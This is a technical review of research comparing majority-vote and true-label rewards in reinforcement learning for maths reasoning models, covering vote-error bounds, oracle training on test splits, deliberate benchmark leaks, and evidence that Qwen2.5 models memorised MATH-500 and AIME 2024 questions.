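Vakada and colleagues trained two models on the 500 test questions of MATH-500, using either votes or true labels as the reward. Only the reward differed between the runs being compared, and each run was repeated three times. They also varied how much of the model they trained. In the "bias-only" runs, they froze the model and learned one vector per layer, which is added to that layer's output. With 28 layers, this meant training 100,352 parameters instead of 7.6 billion. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs.

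| Model | Parameters trained | Votes | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | All | 83.8 ± 0.3 | 85.1 ± 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Bias-only | 79.5 ± 0.7 | 77.3 ± 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All | 77.0 ± 0.5 | 87.9 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bias-only | 76.7 ± 1.6 | 75.5 ± 1.2 |

In the top row, the labelled run scores about one point higher than the label-free run for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which agrees with the original result. The gap is almost eleven points for Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model of the same size. The closeness of the labelled and label-free curves in 2025 therefore depended on the choice of model.

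Vakada and colleagues suggest that the mathematics model's votes were already close to the truth, while the general model's were noisier. But their figures for voting without training show the opposite, with the vote correct on 65.5% of questions for the mathematics model (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) and 73.4% for the general model (Qwen2.5-7B). Their explanation could still be right if the mathematics model's votes improved during training. This is plausible because its final accuracy was 18 points above its starting vote, while the general model's was less than four points above its own.

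In the bias-only runs, training on labels gave no advantage over training on votes. The labelled run scored 1.2 points lower for Qwen2.5-7B, which is within the variation between runs, and 2.2 points lower for the mathematics model, which is harder to put down to chance. One possible reason is that so few parameters can change a model's general habits but cannot correct its answers to particular questions. Consistent with this, the vectors learned from votes carried over to other questions, raising Qwen2.5-7B from 46.3% to 70.9% on 4,500 different MATH problems. However, having so few parameters would explain a tie better than a loss. The labelled run may have scored lower because the vote was an easier target to learn in 200 steps.

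The training recipe can also change which method scores higher. Vakada and colleagues tested another bias-only version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained with a different algorithm on 40,000 separate labelled problems. It scored 75.6% on MATH-500, compared with 72.0% for the label-free version under the same test conditions.

### The chance of a wrong vote

True labels change the rewards only where the vote is wrong, and Vakada and colleagues give a bound on how often that happens. Suppose a question has K possible answers and the model gives G independent responses. Let d be the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the most common wrong one. If this margin is positive, then

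P(wrong vote) ≤ (K − 1) exp(−G d² / 2)

The proof compares the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. Each response scores +1 if it gives the correct answer, −1 if it gives the chosen wrong one, and 0 otherwise, so the expected score is at least d. The wrong answer can tie or win only if the average score over G responses is zero or less, and so at least d below its expected value. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the probability that an average falls far from its expected value, the probability of this is at most exp(−G d² / 2). Adding these probabilities over the K − 1 wrong answers gives the bound.

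For G = 64, d = 0.3 and K = 5, the exponent is −64 × 0.09 / 2 = −2.88, and the bound is 4 × 0.056, or about 22%. With 32 responses the bound is 95%, which is almost uninformative, and with 128 it is 1.3%. The true error rate is usually much lower. If the correct answer has probability 0.44 and each of the four wrong ones 0.14, a vote among 64 responses is wrong well under 1% of the time. The bound is more useful for showing how the number of responses needed grows as the margin shrinks. Halving the margin requires four times as many responses for the same guarantee. At d = 0.1, it takes about 880 responses to bring the bound down to 5%.

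When the margin is negative, more votes make the result worse. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 40% of the time. A single response is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote among three responses is wrong 65% of the time, and a vote among 65 responses is wrong about 95% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general result for two answers. With a negative margin, the probability of error is at least 1 − exp(−G d² / 2), so it approaches 1 as G grows. This happens because a larger sample identifies the model's most likely answer more reliably, even if that answer is wrong. They also point out that the vote doesn't reveal the error, because a model's responses can agree just as strongly on a wrong answer as on a right one.

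Vakada and colleagues found an example in MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images. The benchmark has 49 questions about the age gap between two people in a photograph. The untrained model mostly replied that it could not tell. After training on votes, it answered 0 to all 49 and got one right.

Label-free training should therefore match labelled training when the margin is clearly positive on nearly every question and the sample is large enough. When the margin is negative, true labels help only if the model produces the correct answer at least occasionally.

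### Weak starting models

The margin depends on what the model can already do. Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, compared votes with true labels for base models of four sizes, using the same training set-up for both. Their results on MATH-500, in per cent, were:

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Votes | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
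| 0.5 billion | 23.4 | 0.0 | 33.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8 | 53.6 | 57.4 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 63.8 | 64.4 |
| 7 billion | 58.2 | 73.6 | 73.8 |

The gap shrinks from 33.8 points to 0.2 as the models get larger. The smallest model's early responses to a question often contained no correct answer, so the vote rewarded errors until the model failed completely. A low starting score does not always predict this failure. The 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 3.8% and gained almost 50 points from training on votes, so it must have been able to solve far more problems than its starting score reflected.

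Roy and colleagues also kept the smallest model from collapsing by starting it on easy problems, adding easier synthetic ones, and skipping any question on which no two responses agreed. It then reached 32.8% without labels, one point below the labelled run. Even with true labels, training lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 73.3% to 66.5%.

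### Early gains followed by collapse

Even a model that starts well can fail if it trains on votes for long enough. He et al. trained a model on votes for about 17,000 problems and tried to prevent collapse by tuning the sampling temperature, batch size, number of responses and penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the most stable settings they found, training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

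Rewarding agreement can fail because a model can earn the full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time, and the reward then does nothing to correct it. Other label-free rewards fail differently. When He and colleagues rewarded the probability of the whole response, the responses became very short, because every extra token lowers the product of the probabilities. When they rewarded low uncertainty per token, the model filled its responses with repeated text.

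The time to collapse, which He et al. measured as the number of training steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards were correct, varies between models. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also tended to gain more from ordinary training with true labels. Both label-free and labelled training seem to depend on how well a model's existing abilities suit the task, which researchers call model-task alignment.

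Small datasets were much safer in these experiments. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 raised accuracy, which then stayed stable. In a more extreme test, He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the starting model's vote was wrong. The votes stayed wrong for almost all of training, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose. He and colleagues think a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the model's output probabilities had moved about half as far from their starting values with 32 problems as with 512.

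They conclude that test-time training is a safe use of label-free rewards, but results from Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that safety does not depend on dataset size alone. TTRL collapsed on the 30 questions of AIME 2025 with two small models that started at 0.8% and 0.3%. It improved all five models tested on MATH-500, a set about as large as the one on which training always collapsed for He and colleagues. On 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 72.4% to 76.1% but cut a 1.5-billion-parameter one from 39.5% to 10.9%.

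Wang, Wang and colleagues report the last checkpoint of every run, because someone training without labels would not know when accuracy had started to fall. Choosing the best checkpoint, as in the TTPO comparison, can hide a collapse altogether.

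## Training on the test split compared with training on the training split

Most of the comparisons so far are between true labels and votes on the same test questions. They cannot show how much of a labelled run's gain comes from those particular labels and how much would come from reinforcement learning on any similar questions. Separating the two requires training the same model in the same way on other questions with true labels. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, using four benchmarks that have separate training and test splits.

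### The Oracle Performance Gap

Chen and colleagues train one copy of a model on the training split and another copy, the "oracle", on the test split. They then measure the accuracy of both on the test split and compute the Oracle Performance Gap (OPG):

OPG = (P_oracle − P_train) / P_oracle

P_oracle is the oracle's accuracy, and P_train is the accuracy of the copy trained on the training split. An OPG of 10% means a model that never saw the test questions reaches 90% of the oracle's score.

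Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. The benchmarks were MATH, GSM8K, HeadQA (multiple-choice questions from Spanish medical board exams) and DeepScaler (about 40,000 mathematics problems that they compiled from AIME, AMC and other sources). They trained with GRPO for five passes, sampled five responses per question, and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten evaluation runs.

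| Benchmark | Model | Before training | RL on 20% of training split | RL on whole training split | RL on test split (oracle) | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3B | 62.20 | 65.18 | 64.62 | 64.62 | 0.00 |
| MATH | 7B | 68.80 | 73.28 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K | 3B | 83.02 | 83.93 | 87.04 | 87.98 | 1.07 |
| GSM8K | 7B | 88.40 | 89.58 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16 |
| DeepScaler | 3B | 33.38 | 32.68 | 35.22 | 34.95 | −0.77 |
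| DeepScaler | 7B | 35.70 | 42.09 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66 |
| HeadQA | 3B | 54.96 | 65.90 | 67.24 | 67.57 | 0.49 |
| HeadQA | 7B | 52.24 | 72.90 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53 |

Across the eight rows, the oracle's largest lead is just under one point, and in three of them it has no lead. Chen and colleagues ran sixteen further comparisons in which they changed the algorithm, the model (to Llama-3-8B), the subject, or the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The oracle led in all sixteen, by 0.07 to 1.18 points. The leaked labels therefore probably help a little. Of the three penalty strengths they tried on GSM8K and MATH, the weakest produced the widest gap on both, which would make sense if a model has to move further from its starting point to store answers.

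The OPG formula divides the gap by the oracle's whole score, including what the model scored before training, which can make the gap look small. Dividing by the oracle's gain from training instead gives 1.7% for the 7B model on HeadQA, where training added 23 points, and 19% for the 3B model on GSM8K, where it added five. On MATH, the 3B oracle gained 2.4 points, so any benefit from the labels could only be small.

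### The smaller test split

A test split is usually smaller than the training split, so the oracle is trained on the questions it will be tested on, but on fewer questions overall. To check whether this difference in size masked an advantage of training on the test split, Chen and colleagues also trained on 10%, 20% and 50% of each training split. They report that the gap stayed low at every size.

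That is true of MATH, where even 10% of the training split brought both models within a point of the oracle. It is less true of GSM8K, which has 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions. The 20% subset is the closest match to the test split in size and, if every run made the same five passes, in the number of updates. After training on that subset, the 3B model scored four points less than its oracle and the 7B model 2.3 points less. Training on the leaked labels therefore gave higher GSM8K scores than training on a similar amount of ordinary data, but training on the full training split, with five times as many questions, closed nearly all of the gap.

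### The gap under supervised fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues ran the same comparison with SFT and found much larger gaps. For the 3B and 7B models respectively, the OPG was 22% and 35% on MATH, 17% and 36% on DeepScaler, and 25% and 32% on HeadQA. On GSM8K it was just under 5% for both. They present this as the normal generalisation gap, which disappears under reinforcement learning.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because SFT mostly made the models worse. The 7B model scored 68.8% on MATH before training, 64.2% after SFT on the test split, 42.0% after SFT on training questions with worked solutions written by another model, and 23.6% after SFT on the training split's standard question-answer pairs. In seven of the eight cases, the SFT oracle did no better than the untrained model. On HeadQA, the two oracle scores match the untrained scores to the second decimal place, which looks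 more like a copying error than a real result.

These oracles cannot have learned the test answers well, so they are a poor guide to how much leaked solutions can add to a score. Their training was also very light, since five passes through the GSM8K test split at 512 examples per update come to about 15 updates.

### Deliberate leaks in SFT and in reinforcement learning

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately included test questions in training, mainly to test whether detectors could identify the contamination. Their scores are also more useful for comparing SFT with reinforcement learning, because SFT improved the models in this study.

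Wang and colleagues used six benchmarks: OlympiadBench, GPQA-Diamond, Minerva, AMC 2023 and two years of AIME. They leaked a random half of each, 622 questions in total. For SFT, a stronger model, QwQ-32B, attempted each question up to 64 times. They kept a solution that reached the right answer if there was one, and otherwise a wrong one. They mixed three copies of each solution into 10,000 ordinary examples for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and nine copies into 30,000 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the reinforcement learning that followed, they added two copies of each leaked question to 4,096 ordinary problems and trained for one pass. The table shows average accuracy over the six benchmarks, in per cent.

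| SFT data | RL data | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 38.41 | 33.25 |
| Clean + test items | None | 47.23 | 40.68 |
| Clean | Clean | 40.53 | 35.37 |
| Clean | Clean + test items | 39.72 | 37.59 |
| Clean + test items | Clean | 45.55 | 41.68 |
| Clean + test items | Clean + test items | 44.96 | 38.99 |

Leaking worked solutions into supervised fine-tuning (SFT) added 8.8 points for Qwen and 7.4 for Llama. Leaking the questions into reinforcement learning had no consistent effect. After clean SFT, it lowered Qwen's average by 0.8 points and raised Llama's by 2.2, but after contaminated SFT it lowered both. Most of Llama's gain came from the two AIME exams, which together have only 60 questions.

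The reinforcement-learning runs were so short that even the clean version added only 2.1 points to either model. Wang and colleagues say that they kept the training short to save money and that reasoning models usually need thousands of steps to improve much. Each leaked question also came up only twice in reinforcement learning, whereas SFT ran for five passes and trained Qwen on each leaked solution 15 times and Llama 45 times. The table therefore shows that a small amount of RL on leaked labels does little, but it doesn't show what a large amount would do.

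### Why a worked solution teaches more than a reward

Even with the same amount of training, SFT would have an advantage, because a worked solution contains far more information than a reward. An AIME answer is one of 1,000 whole numbers, so specifying it takes about 10 bits. A 0-or-1 reward carries at most one bit, and it carries that much only when the model is right half the time. If the model is right 2% of the time, the reward is nearly always 0 and carries about 0.14 bits on average.

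In SFT, by contrast, each token of the worked solution is a separate training target. QwQ-32B's solutions could be up to 32,768 tokens long. Suppose a solution has 10,000 tokens and the smaller model's loss on it is low, averaging 0.3 bits per token. The solution then contains 3,000 bits that the smaller model could not already predict. Most of those bits describe QwQ-32B's style of reasoning rather than the answer, but they include methods that the smaller model might never have found by sampling.

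So a leak through SFT can also teach something general. Wang and colleagues took several models that were already strong reasoners and fine-tuned them on the leaked halves alone, for seven passes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 48.4% to 60.1% on average, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose only from 54.4% to 57.1%. In the models they examined, confidence in responses rose about as much for unseen questions as for leaked ones, so the gain did not come only from memorised answers.

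### SFT on the test set can lower accuracy at first

More information per question does not always raise accuracy quickly. Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (*Learning on the Job*, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on QwQ-32B's solutions to the AMC 2023 and AIME 2025 test sets. Accuracy on these questions first fell to nearly 0% and took hundreds of updates to start rising. After 200 updates, the model copied superficial features of QwQ-32B's writing, such as "Wait", but then repeated "actually" over and over.

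A control experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the GSM8K test set with human-written solutions, to rule out QwQ-32B's long solutions as the cause. Accuracy dropped after one full pass, and the model overfit to the solutions only later. On a question about the heights of three trees, the original model correctly calculated half of 108, minus 6, as 48. After one pass, it wrote in the terse style of the human solutions and got 60.

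Hübotter and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between the training text and what the model would write itself. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses, so it changes the model's behaviour more gradually. The results of Wang and colleagues are compatible with this, because their leaked solutions were a small part of a much larger set, and the model could learn the solutions' style from thousands of other examples. Chen and colleagues trained their SFT oracles without such extra examples, and may have stopped during the initial drop.

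### Harder, shifted and counterfactual problems

Chen and colleagues attribute the near-zero gap under reinforcement learning to the benchmarks. They ran three stress tests to look for weaknesses that an average score would hide.

The difficulty test used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort MATH problems into five levels. A separate copy of the model was trained on each level, and every copy was tested on all five training sets, so each copy is an oracle for its own level. The 7B oracle beat the average of the other four copies by 2.6 points at level 1 and 9.1 points at level 5. For the 3B model, the lead grew from 1.5 to 4.9 points. Yet the five 7B copies had almost the same overall averages, from 78.6% to 80.1%. The gap on a whole benchmark can therefore be near zero even when there is a real gap on its hardest questions, because the model answers most of the easy ones correctly whatever it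 trains on.

The level-5 copy may have led because it had practised on hard problems or because it had practised on those particular problems. Its score on other level-5 problems should help separate these explanations, but the results conflict. Training on level 5 raised the 7B model's score by 12 points on the problems it had trained on and by 2.5 points on new ones, as memorisation would predict. The 3B model gained 3 points on the trained problems and 25 on new ones. The new set seems to have only 40 problems per level, since its scores change in steps of 2.5 points, and Chen and colleagues selected the checkpoints for the two tests differently.

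The distribution test used 44,785 problems from the same benchmarks. Chen and colleagues trained each model on 2,000 problems with similar content, then tested it on five sets of 80 problems that were progressively less similar. The 7B model gained 7.25, 6.50, 5.00 and 1.25 points over the untrained model on the first four sets and lost 2.50 on the last. The 3B model went from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75. Both models show a downward trend, but the losses on the last set amount to only two or three questions.

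In the counterfactual test, the model had to apply a false rule in place of a familiar one. One problem defined the number of divisors of a number as the sum, rather than the product, of its prime exponents each increased by one. By that rule 12 has five divisors, but the model applied the usual rule and answered six. The 7B model's accuracy was 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on counterfactual ones, and the 3B model's was 64.2% and 36.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models recite knowledge instead of reasoning. However, they report no counterfactual scores for the untrained models, so the drop cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning. The counterfactual problems may also have been harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, and three doctoral students who checked a sample of 50 judged about 5% unsolvable.

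Only the difficulty test compares models that had seen the test questions with models that had not. The other two tests show that skills learned by reinforcement learning can be narrow, which is a separate question from whether leaked labels raise a score.

### Redundant benchmarks or general skills

The small gap has at least two possible explanations. Chen and colleagues favour redundancy, meaning that the training and test splits are so similar that training on either teaches everything the test requires. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may strengthen general skills and teach the model hardly any individual answers, in which case the gap would also be small on a varied benchmark.

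If redundancy were the whole explanation, SFT on the two splits should also give similar scores. Chen and colleagues found large SFT gaps on the same benchmarks, which would count against their own explanation if those oracles were more trustworthy. Wang and Heckel trained on half of MATH-500 and saw almost equal accuracy on the other half. This result fits both explanations, since two random halves of one benchmark are bound to be alike.

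The best evidence for general skills comes from *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026). They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning in four fields, including mathematics. They then taught a second copy to imitate the trained model while restricting its changes to a small set of adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five values. On average, the second copy's changes were 14,796 times more compressible than the trained model's, and it kept 84% to 97% of the trained model's accuracy.

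Compression matters here because a small change has little room for stored answers. Suppose that C bits are enough to describe the change and that the training set has m questions drawn at random from some population. Leaving out small terms, Zhu and colleagues prove that accuracy on new questions from that population is, with high probability, no lower than training accuracy minus

√(C ln 2 / 2m)

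In mathematics, m was 456,285 and this penalty was about 7 or 8 percentage points, so C was between roughly 6,000 and 8,500 bits, or about one kilobyte. Storing 456,285 answers at 10 bits each would take more than 4.5 million bits. Nearly all of the improvement that remained after compression must therefore come from something many questions have in common. Across the four fields, the guaranteed accuracy on new questions was 9 to 51 points higher than the untrained model's.

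The argument does not extend to a leaked-label run on a small benchmark. With 500 questions and a change of 7,000 bits, the formula gives a penalty of more than 200 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. Storing 500 answers at 10 bits each would take 5,000 bits, so they would fit even in the compressed change. The uncompressed change has far more room and could contain stored answers alongside the general skills.

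Another, simpler explanation for the small gap is that the oracles did not train long enough to memorize much. Five passes with five responses each give 25 rewarded responses per test question, while Zuo and colleagues used 320 per question on MATH-500. Reinforcement learning can teach a particular answer with enough repetition, as the single-example run on the wind problem showed.

Hübotter and colleagues compared reinforcement learning directly on the test questions (the oracle) with their main method, which trains a model on about 1,000 problems selected from a large collection for their resemblance to the test questions. The main method never uses the test labels, and they removed overlapping problems from most of the collection. On AIME 2025 and the programming benchmark Codeforces, the oracle improved the model slightly faster and levelled off at a higher accuracy. If the oracle used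 the same settings as their other runs (about 250 steps with eight questions each), it went through the 30 AIME questions about 67 times. The benchmarks were also harder than most of those in the study by Chen and colleagues, so either the difficulty or the repetition could explain the wider gap.

Their other results show how much a model can improve without test labels. Qwen3-8B, without thinking mode, scored 69.6% on MATH-500 before training. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen problems from the collection, which included programming and general reasoning, raised the score to 82.5%, and training on 1,000 selected problems raised it to 85.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from reinforcement learning on almost any problems, and the rest came from choosing relevant ones.

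A researcher could test for stored answers by changing some of the labels before training the oracle. The false labels would have to be wrong answers that the model already gives occasionally, or it would never earn a reward for them. The model would start giving these wrong answers if it was storing labels, but would keep giving the true ones if it had only improved its general skills. Repeating the run with 5, 50 and 500 passes would show how much exposure the model needs to store a label. Testing for redundancy requires a test split whose problems are unlike those in the training split. If redundancy explains the small gap, the oracle should then score much higher than a model trained on the training split.

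## Benchmark questions already memorised by Qwen2.5

Most of the comparisons so far use Qwen models that had probably already seen the test, even though the comparisons treat the starting model as one that has not. In July 2025, Wu and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5 could complete many questions from MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024 when given only the beginning. This undeclared contamination was in the model before any leaked-label or label-free training began.

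### Two tests with truncated questions

Wu and colleagues cut each question at 40%, 60% or 80% of its length and gave the model only the first part. The model continued the text, always picking its most probable next token. They measured how often the continuation reproduced the missing part of the question exactly, and how often it contained the right answer. They also computed ROUGE-L, which gives credit for partial matches based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

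In one example, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were given the opening words of a question about 2^24 and perfect powers, up to "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question, including the number 2^24, and then solved it correctly. Llama-3.1-8B produced a different question, about divisors, and added five answer options.

The table shows how often four base models reproduced the rest of a question exactly from its first 60%, in per cent.

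| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 32.0 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The contrast between the two AIME years is hard to explain unless Qwen2.5 saw the earlier questions in training. The exams have the same format and similar difficulty, but the 2025 exam took place after Qwen2.5 was released. LiveMathBench, a collection of newly written problems, gives the same result. Among the Qwen3 base models, the share of MATH-500 reproduced rises with size, from 21.8% at four billion parameters to 43.6% at fourteen billion. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the truncation test in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* and found no sign of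 memorisation in Llama-3.1-8B or the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2-7B. They did find signs of it in Qwen3-8B, though later training affected recall less there than in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

The 80% cut is less informative because the end of a question is sometimes easy to guess. Given the first 80% of each question, Llama-3.1-8B completed 17.8% of those in MATH-500 and 10% of those in AIME 2025.

### Right answers to incomplete questions

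When given only 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly and Llama-3.1-8B answered 2.4%. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the models, because Llama-3.1-8B answered only 1.6% correctly under the same conditions even when given the complete questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version tuned to follow instructions, is a fairer baseline. The next table shows accuracy by how much of the question the model was given.

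| Model and benchmark | Complete | 80% | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 72.2 | 63.8 | 53.6 | 41.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 43.6 | 24.8 | 15.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC | 53.0 | 53.0 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 7.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

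When three-fifths of each MATH-500 question was removed, Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept 57% of its accuracy, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 17%. On AIME 2024, the Qwen model answered four of the 30 questions correctly whether it saw all of the text or less than half. On AIME 2025, it answered five correctly when shown the complete questions and none when shown only the first 60% of each.

LiveMathBench is a weak control for this measure because the model solves only 7% of the complete problems, so its accuracy can't fall much. The stronger evidence is that the model reproduced none of the questions exactly when given only the first 40% or 60% of the text.

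Some of the continuations look like memorised solutions as well as memorised questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 40% of an AIME 2024 problem about counting triples of non-negative integers. The excerpt ended before the two equations that the triples must satisfy, but the model supplied both, including one that contains the number 6,000,000. It then wrote a program to search for the triples and, without the program being run, wrote "601" as its output and gave 601 as the answer, which is correct.

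### What the tests can establish

A model is very unlikely to guess an equation with 6,000,000 in it, so reproducing a question exactly from only its early part is strong evidence that the model saw it in training. It is weaker evidence that the model knows the answer. Given 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 17 of the 30 AIME 2024 questions but gave the right answer to only four. The answer test cannot distinguish recalling the answer from recalling the question and then solving it, and it also counts correct answers reached by luck.

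Failure to reproduce a question is much weaker evidence about contamination than success is. Alibaba made Qwen3-8B by training Qwen3-8B-Base further, so the later model has had at least as much exposure to the questions. Yet when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen3-8B completed only 5.8% of them, against 32.0% for the base model. On AMC, it completed none, against 41.0% for the base model. An auditor with access only to the finished model could have missed most of the contamination. The prompt format also affects the results. When Wu and colleagues put the truncated questions in Qwen's official chat template, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 60% of each question shown dropped from 53.6% to 20.2%.

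The tests also do not show at which stage of training the model saw the questions. Wu and colleagues attribute the memorisation to web pages collected for pre-training, which is plausible because the base models show the strongest effect. But developers often add selected mathematical material late in a base model's training, and a question copied from there would produce the same test results. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduces more than twice as many MATH-500 questions as Qwen2.5-7B, so its extra mathematical training may have repeated them. Questions used in reinforcement learning would be harder to detect with these tests, because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own responses and not on the wording of the question.

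### Why memorised answers would narrow the gap

Wu and colleagues did not compare labelled with label-free training on the benchmarks they audited, so any conclusion about upper bounds drawn from their results is an inference, though a fairly direct one.

If a model recalls the right answer to a question 70% of the time, a vote among 64 responses is wrong at most 0.6% of the time. This figure comes from a bound that Wang, Wang and colleagues prove for questions with two possible answers. It also holds for questions with more, because an answer with over half of the votes always wins. The pseudo-label is therefore almost certain to match the true label, in which case the labelled run has no extra information about that question.

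Any gap must then come from the other questions. If true labels were worth ten points on questions that the model had not memorised, and nothing on the rest, a benchmark with no memorised questions would show a ten-point gap. With 54.6% of the questions memorised, the gap would be 4.5 points. (This ignores spillover between questions and treats a reproduced question as one whose answer the model knows, which is generous.)

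The gap between the label-free run and the run trained on labelled test questions narrows whether the model reliably solves the questions or recalls their answers, because it votes correctly in both cases. If it solves them, voting should work about as well on new questions of the same kind. If it recalls the answers, the supposedly label-free run has already had the labels through pre-training, so a small gap is little evidence about learning without labels.

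Memorisation matters most for MATH-500, where Zuo and colleagues made their original comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It explains less on AIME 2024. The model could reproduce the wording of many of those questions, but it gave only four right answers in the truncation test, and TTRL brought its average accuracy to 40.2%. In a later comparison by Zhao and colleagues, label-free training came within two points of the labelled run on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. That comparison used Qwen3-8B-Base, which reproduces questions from all three benchmarks.

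To test directly whether memorisation narrows the gap between training with votes and training with labels, one could train a copy of the model each way on all 500 MATH-500 questions. One could then compare the gap on questions the model could reproduce before training with the gap on equally difficult questions it could not. If memorisation narrows the gap, most of the overall gap should come from the questions the model could not reproduce.

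### Evidence from less direct comparisons

The controlled runs by Vakada and colleagues fit the inference in that the gap was much smaller for Qwen2.5-Math-7B than for Qwen2.5-7B, which reproduces far less of MATH-500. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B's votes were less accurate than Qwen2.5-7B's before training, when memorised answers should already have helped them. The two models differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot show whether the inference is correct.

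In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared votes with true labels on more varied tasks. They also ran the truncation test on KOR-Bench, whose reasoning problems are designed to depend little on prior knowledge, and found no exact reproduction at any truncation point. The table shows accuracy for three of their test sets: MATH-500, the Operation problems from KOR-Bench, and the computer-generated puzzles in SynLogic.

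| Model | Test set | Before training | Votes | True labels | Share of labelled gain achieved with votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 40.8 | 69.4 | 71.0 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Operation | 27.2 | 56.4 | 82.4 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SynLogic | 1.5 | 2.8 | 42.6 | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 32.5 | 37.7 | 38.6 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Operation | 60.4 | 67.2 | 76.0 | 44% |
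| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SynLogic | 0.8 | 1.5 | 21.0 | 3% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap is narrow on the benchmark it has partly memorised and wide on the other two, as the inference predicts. But a small gap can evidently arise without memorisation. Llama models show little sign of having memorised MATH-500, and their gap there is still under one point because true labels added only six points.

These runs also did not train on the test questions. Both models learned from one set of mathematics problems and one set of SynLogic puzzles. The wide gap on Operation may therefore reflect how often the votes were wrong on the training puzzles, rather than whether the models had seen the Operation problems.

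Wu, Wang and colleagues reject contamination as the underlying cause. They argue that votes and other imperfect rewards work when the model is already good at the task, which they measure by pass@k. Their best evidence is a run of TTRL on the test questions. After 30 steps, accuracy on Operation had risen from 27.2% to 55.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 60.4% to 83.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On SynLogic, where both models started near zero, accuracy hardly changed.

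That is a good argument against the claim that label-free gains *require* memorised answers, but a weaker one against the claim that memorised answers narrow the gap on MATH-500, since memorisation can itself give a model a high pass@k. Wu, Wang and colleagues report no labelled run on the Operation test questions. Such a run would have shown how wide the gap is on a benchmark that the model handles well and has apparently not seen.

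### Looking for recall inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues tried to observe the recall directly. They took 128 MATH-500 questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B got wrong before training with spurious rewards and right afterwards. A detector that reads the model's internal activity at layer 19 flagged 79 of them as memorised, but none of the 30 questions from AIME 2025 and none of 100 from LiveMathBench. When they halved the activity of 50 selected neurons in that layer on the flagged questions, 19 of the 128 correct answers became wrong.

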